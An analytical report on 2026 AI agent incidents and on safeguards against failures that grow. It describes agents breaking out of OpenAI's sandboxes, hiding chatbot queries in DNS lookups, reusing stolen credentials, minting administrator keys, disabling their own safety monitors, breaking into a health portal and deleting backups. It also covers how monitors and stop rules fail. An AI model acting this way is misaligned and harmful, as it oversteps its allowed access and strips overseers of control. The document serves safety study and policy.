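But a repair can block one route to a failure without fixing its cause. For example, agents soon reached the internet again after OpenAI replaced its compromised Artifactory service. The later repairs were more thorough, partly because the incident had become public and much more serious. It is impossible to tell whether a similar failure would have prompted the same effort if nobody outside OpenAI had noticed it.

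Christiano also warned that if companies become good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to frighten governments into action before a very large one. Cotra worries that future groups of agents will hide their tracks better, so the July break-in could be one of the last clear warnings. Both arguments hold only if dangerous faults remain after the visible ones have gone. If repairs remove the underlying causes, fewer incidents would mean that the systems were safer. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case from the number of incidents alone.

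Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and put better safeguards in place afterwards. Society would therefore have to learn everything it needed from smaller failures. Even that might not be possible with gradual disempowerment, because a slow loss of influence has no obvious accident to investigate.

### What small incidents reveal about very large ones

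Thousands of agent failures have occurred without a catastrophe, which is the simplest objection to the idea that they could end in one. This record is good evidence that most failures stay small, but it is too short to show whether the risk of a rare catastrophe is high or low. If catastrophes happened at random at a steady rate, a year without any would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. It would take 30 years without one to bring that limit down to one every ten years.

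Many small incidents don't solve this problem, because the chance of a very large one depends on the tail of the severity distribution, meaning how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more harmful. Suppose agents cause 4,000 incidents a year, each costing at least $10,000, and the chance that an incident costs more than x times this minimum is x^(−α). A higher α means that severe incidents are rarer.

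| α | Chance that an incident costs over $1 million | Chance that it costs over $10 billion | Average wait for one over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 250 years |
| 1.25 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 32 million | 8,000 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 250,000 years |

Doubling the number of incidents would halve the wait for a disaster, while lowering α from 1.5 to 1 would shorten it by a factor of 1,000. A company could therefore have fewer incidents each year and still face a greater risk of disaster if α fell.

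The tail is also hard to estimate. If researchers had reliable costs for 100 incidents and estimated α at 1.25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 1.5, so every row in the table would be compatible with their data. In practice, most reports of agent failures don't give a cost, and they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

Compounding can make very large chains of failures more likely. When the growth factor is 0.9, one failure has practically no chance of starting a chain of 10,000 failures. When it is 1, the chance is about 0.8%. Most chains are short in both cases, so someone who saw only the small incidents might not notice the difference.

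Even a perfect record of past losses might be a poor guide to future ones. A working limit on what agents can spend or control could prevent the largest losses in the table, while a new ability could make possible a kind of harm unlike any earlier incident. Lasting loss of control may not follow the same statistical distribution as deleted databases and stolen passwords, so counting those incidents can't give the probability of a takeover.

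### How informed people read 2026

Experts have drawn different conclusions from the year's incidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was among the most worried. At a November summit organised by Hindustan Times, he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The newspaper reported him as saying that significant losses of control were already happening. He said agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

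OpenAI's own account supports part of this. Agents took full control of one of its machines and administrator control of a service that many of its sandboxes shared, but the account doesn't show what proportion of the company's computers they controlled. Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's systems ran on a different model from most of those that had attacked Hugging Face, so the same agents didn't simply leave and come back. Russell's market example is plausible, given the speed of the 2010 Flash Crash, but that crash also showed that an automatic pause can help stop a chain of failures.

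In September, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations presented its first report to the General Assembly. Hindustan Times says it defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is useful because it doesn't require superhuman intelligence or a wish to dominate. But it might cover an agent that nobody could stop for an hour as well as one that nobody could ever stop, so a rise in loss-of-control events would not show that a permanent loss was near.

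Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% in a reply to a colleague who had resigned. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superhuman system safe. The newspaper's report includes no calculation behind the figure. It is a considered personal judgement from someone with inside knowledge, but nobody could derive it from the incidents of 2026, for the same reasons that the probability of extreme outcomes is so hard to estimate.

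In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May before the Hugging Face break-in, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to writers who treat advanced AI less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions. Their objection applies most clearly to scenarios that describe AI's actions in detail but mostly leave out how courts, companies and voters will react. It applies less to METR's findings, which concern what agents could do inside four particular companies and how those companies could stop them.

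## What stops a small failure from growing?

People can stop a failure from growing without removing its cause. The shop's agents may go on making bad refund decisions, but if each bad decision causes fewer than one more on average, every chain of them eventually ends. Several partial measures can achieve this together even if none would be enough alone.

Suppose ten agents read each bad decision and each has a 15% chance of repeating it, so the growth factor is 1.5. If the shop restricts permissions so that only seven agents can read each decision, the factor falls to 1.05. If a warning on doubtful decisions then cuts the chance of repeating a bad one from 15% to 12%, the factor falls to 0.84. A chain then averages about six failures (1/(1 − 0.84) = 6.25).

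This calculation assumes that the warning works equally well on the agents that still have access. If it works only on the three that have lost access, it adds nothing. The result depends on how far the two measures prevent the same failures:

| Failures the two measures prevent | Growth factor | Average chain |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely different ones | 0.75 | 4 |
| Overlapping only by chance | 0.84 | 6.25 |
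| The second prevents only what the first already does | 1.05 | No limit |

A single fault may also disable both measures, which is called a common-cause failure. If a faulty update removes both the permission limits and the warnings, the factor returns to 1.5, and one bad decision leads to about 58 bad decisions in the tenth round.

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 combine measures in this way, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

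### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

An agent can't pass a mistake to a system it can't reach. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their task requires and routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway, limited to approved destinations where possible.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from each mistake. If the shop holds every refund for a day before paying it, and staff find 80% of the bad ones in that time, the losses fall by 80% even though the agent is no more accurate. However, honest customers wait a day longer. The agent must also be unable to disable the means of undoing its actions, unlike at PocketOS, where the agent could delete the backups.

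A permission can allow more than it appears to. In September, OpenAI's training sandboxes blocked ordinary internet traffic but still let agents look up website addresses through the domain name system (DNS). DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that an agent trying to identify a blogger hid questions to an outside chatbot in these lookups. The agent first asked for the capital of France, and the chatbot answered "Paris". OpenAI has since restricted the lookups to a short list of domains and record types.

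Agents can also obtain credentials that nobody gave them. In July, they used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn through its own settings. Even withdrawing a company's own credentials may not be enough. OpenAI says that by 19 July, agents had recovered the key Artifactory used to recognise administrators, so they could make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted better ways to contain agents by limiting what they are authorised to do.

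### Separate agents and fresh machines

If each run starts on a new machine that the company deletes afterwards, an agent can't leave notes or passwords there for later agents. The agencies recommend using such single-use infrastructure where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. The July attacks support this advice, because agents running on a second model regained control of Artifactory with keys that earlier agents had left in its storage.

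Starting an agent on a clean machine doesn't remove what agents have left elsewhere. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible.

Separation has drawbacks too. OpenAI trains agents to work together because this makes them faster, and agents that can't communicate lose that advantage. Deleting a machine can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The agencies therefore advise keeping the model, its environment and its logs for as long as investigators need them, according to National Law Review.

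Moving an agent to a clean machine doesn't undo what it learned in training. An agent that earned rewards for using an unofficial message board may look for another one there. For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means restarting in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Some changes to training can limit emergent misalignment, but a company may still have to discard a model. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident and would use a new run instead, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

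### Instructions and production safeguards

The agents in the July attack ran without the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. OpenAI later created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production instructions and software reduced these attacks by as much as a hundredfold or more. OpenAI's report attributes the result to ChatGPT's software in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another.

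OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" system on records of the July attack. In this system, a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

The hundredfold reduction is very large for a measure that OpenAI already uses. But the company was testing its own safeguards, after the event, against a failure it already understood. It also reports only the relative change. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten that do, and those ten could cause a large failure if other agents can use what they find.

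OpenAI had switched off its filters to measure how well its models could hack, but such a test may not require removing every safeguard. An instruction to attack only the practice program might hide little of a model's ability, and the agencies recommend telling agents clearly what their task includes and excludes.

### Stop rules and named people

An alarm limits the damage only if it leads someone to stop the agents. After the alarm on 27 June, nobody stopped them because on-call staff at OpenAI advised that the test could continue. Under a rule introduced after the July attack, staff who are paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

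The September incident showed how such a rule can fail. The agent got its first answer from the outside chatbot at 09:50, the monitor raised a top-priority alarm at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run didn't end until 12:34. An automatic stop should have ended it sooner but didn't work as expected, so someone had to stop the run by hand, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*. A failure that doubled every half-hour, as the July message board roughly did at first, would double in the 30 minutes the rule allows and grow about 32-fold in two and a half hours.

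Whether a stop rule triggers also depends on how the company ranks incidents. In October, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safety monitoring, but neither case was severe enough to trigger an automatic stop, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). OpenAI has since changed auto-review so it can halt work when an agent tries to disable monitoring.

False alarms are the main cost of pausing. If one alarm in 12 is real and each pause costs $50,000, a company spends $600,000 for every real failure it stops. That is cheap if the failure would have become a break-in at another company, but expensive if it would have ended by itself. After eleven false alarms, staff may also be tempted to ignore the real one.

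An automatic stop avoids this temptation because nobody has to decide in the moment, as with the trading pause in the Flash Crash. The agencies recommend shutdown policies that also apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff would then treat a silent monitor as a possible fault. Work should restart only if senior leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk, which makes them clearly responsible for the decision.

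### Independent checks

A second safeguard helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. After the September incident, OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough alone. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If one faulty settings file can disable both, both could fail at once close to 1% of the time.

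The agencies apply the same idea to investigations. They advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident. They also recommend keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and treating anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the model that monitors it.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). These monitors are cheap, but they may miss the same things as the agents they monitor.

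Outside auditors are less likely to share a company's assumptions, and the agencies recommend using them. Critics cited in Johnson's article say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. That criticism only partly applies to the July attack, because OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Security firms know how intruders move through a network, while METR has more experience with why models misbehave. Both need access to confidential systems, and both can still miss a problem if the company limits what they may examine. The independent review of the July attack, for example, excluded OpenAI's security and its response to the early alerts.

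### Reporting near misses

A near miss can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm, but only if someone recognises it. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the September incident, it found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS. Its monitor had underrated some of these cases. Mediafax reports that when an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, the monitor sometimes treated this as evidence that the agent hadn't got out. If staff had investigated those cases as near misses, they might have closed the DNS gap before September.

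A warning must also reach someone who can act on it. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May chose not to stop the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's report doesn't describe such a decision.

Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets a set definition. Near misses fit more easily into information sharing, because a company can warn others about a weakness before anyone knows whether the law required a report.

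In September, OpenAI announced that it would publish reports of misaligned behaviour even before it had fully fixed the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Earlier disclosure lets other developers look for the same fault sooner, but it may also help attackers and give evidence to people suing the company. It can also make a company that searches carefully for faults look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

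Slow reporting leaves the affected organisation unable to respond. An OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines broke into the Australian health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. The government said the agent had seen some private files but no individuals' personal data. If the agent had taken working passwords, anyone who obtained them could have used them throughout the delay.

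### Gaps in the ten practices

The agencies give their most detailed advice for developers testing unreleased models with some safeguards off, the kind of work that led to the July attack. For companies that use finished agents, they say only that the practices "may also apply", although PocketOS lost its data in ordinary use. They also ask developers to score how severe incidents are but leave a common scale for future work, so two companies could score the same event differently.

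The Mitiga executive who criticised the agencies' definition of a control incident also argues in TechRadar that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies advise developers to notify organisations whose systems their agents compromised and give them timelines and records, but this helps only after the developer has discovered the attack. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the practices are not written mainly for companies in that position.

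The agencies can't force anyone to follow the practices, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Their definitions could also appear in contracts, insurance forms and court cases. A developer that ignored the practices might pay more for insurance or find it harder to defend itself after an incident.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows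 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether it met the definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Neither state's law requires developers to hire an independent auditor. Illinois's SB 315 addresses both audits and incident reports.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. An incident counts as serious only if it led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so most near misses don't qualify. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents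 in the July attack ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, so the exemption might have covered them.

The Act requires companies to evaluate these general-purpose models, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Most of its separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

The reporting rules also depend on companies noticing incidents. A 72-hour deadline does little good if a company takes two months to discover the failure.

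### When a safeguard causes the accident

Charles Perrow warned that safety devices make a system more complex and can cause accidents of their own. For example, in the July attack, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which the company used partly to limit their direct contact with outside services.

One of the October cases is closer still to the unexpected interactions that Perrow described. An agent that had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app took this as permission to switch off safety alerts to the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The instruction was meant to prevent leaks, and the alerts were meant to reveal misbehaviour. Each was sensible by itself, but together they left the security team without a warning.

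Testing the safeguards can be dangerous too. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously, which could reveal weaknesses sooner than occasional checks by people. But the agencies recommend using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems.

Perrow's warning applies less to measures that make a system simpler. Removing a permission or a shared service leaves fewer connections through which a failure can spread, whereas a new monitor needs its own access, maintenance and protection. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, which closed the route used in July. But agents still need software, and any new way of supplying it will connect them to another system.
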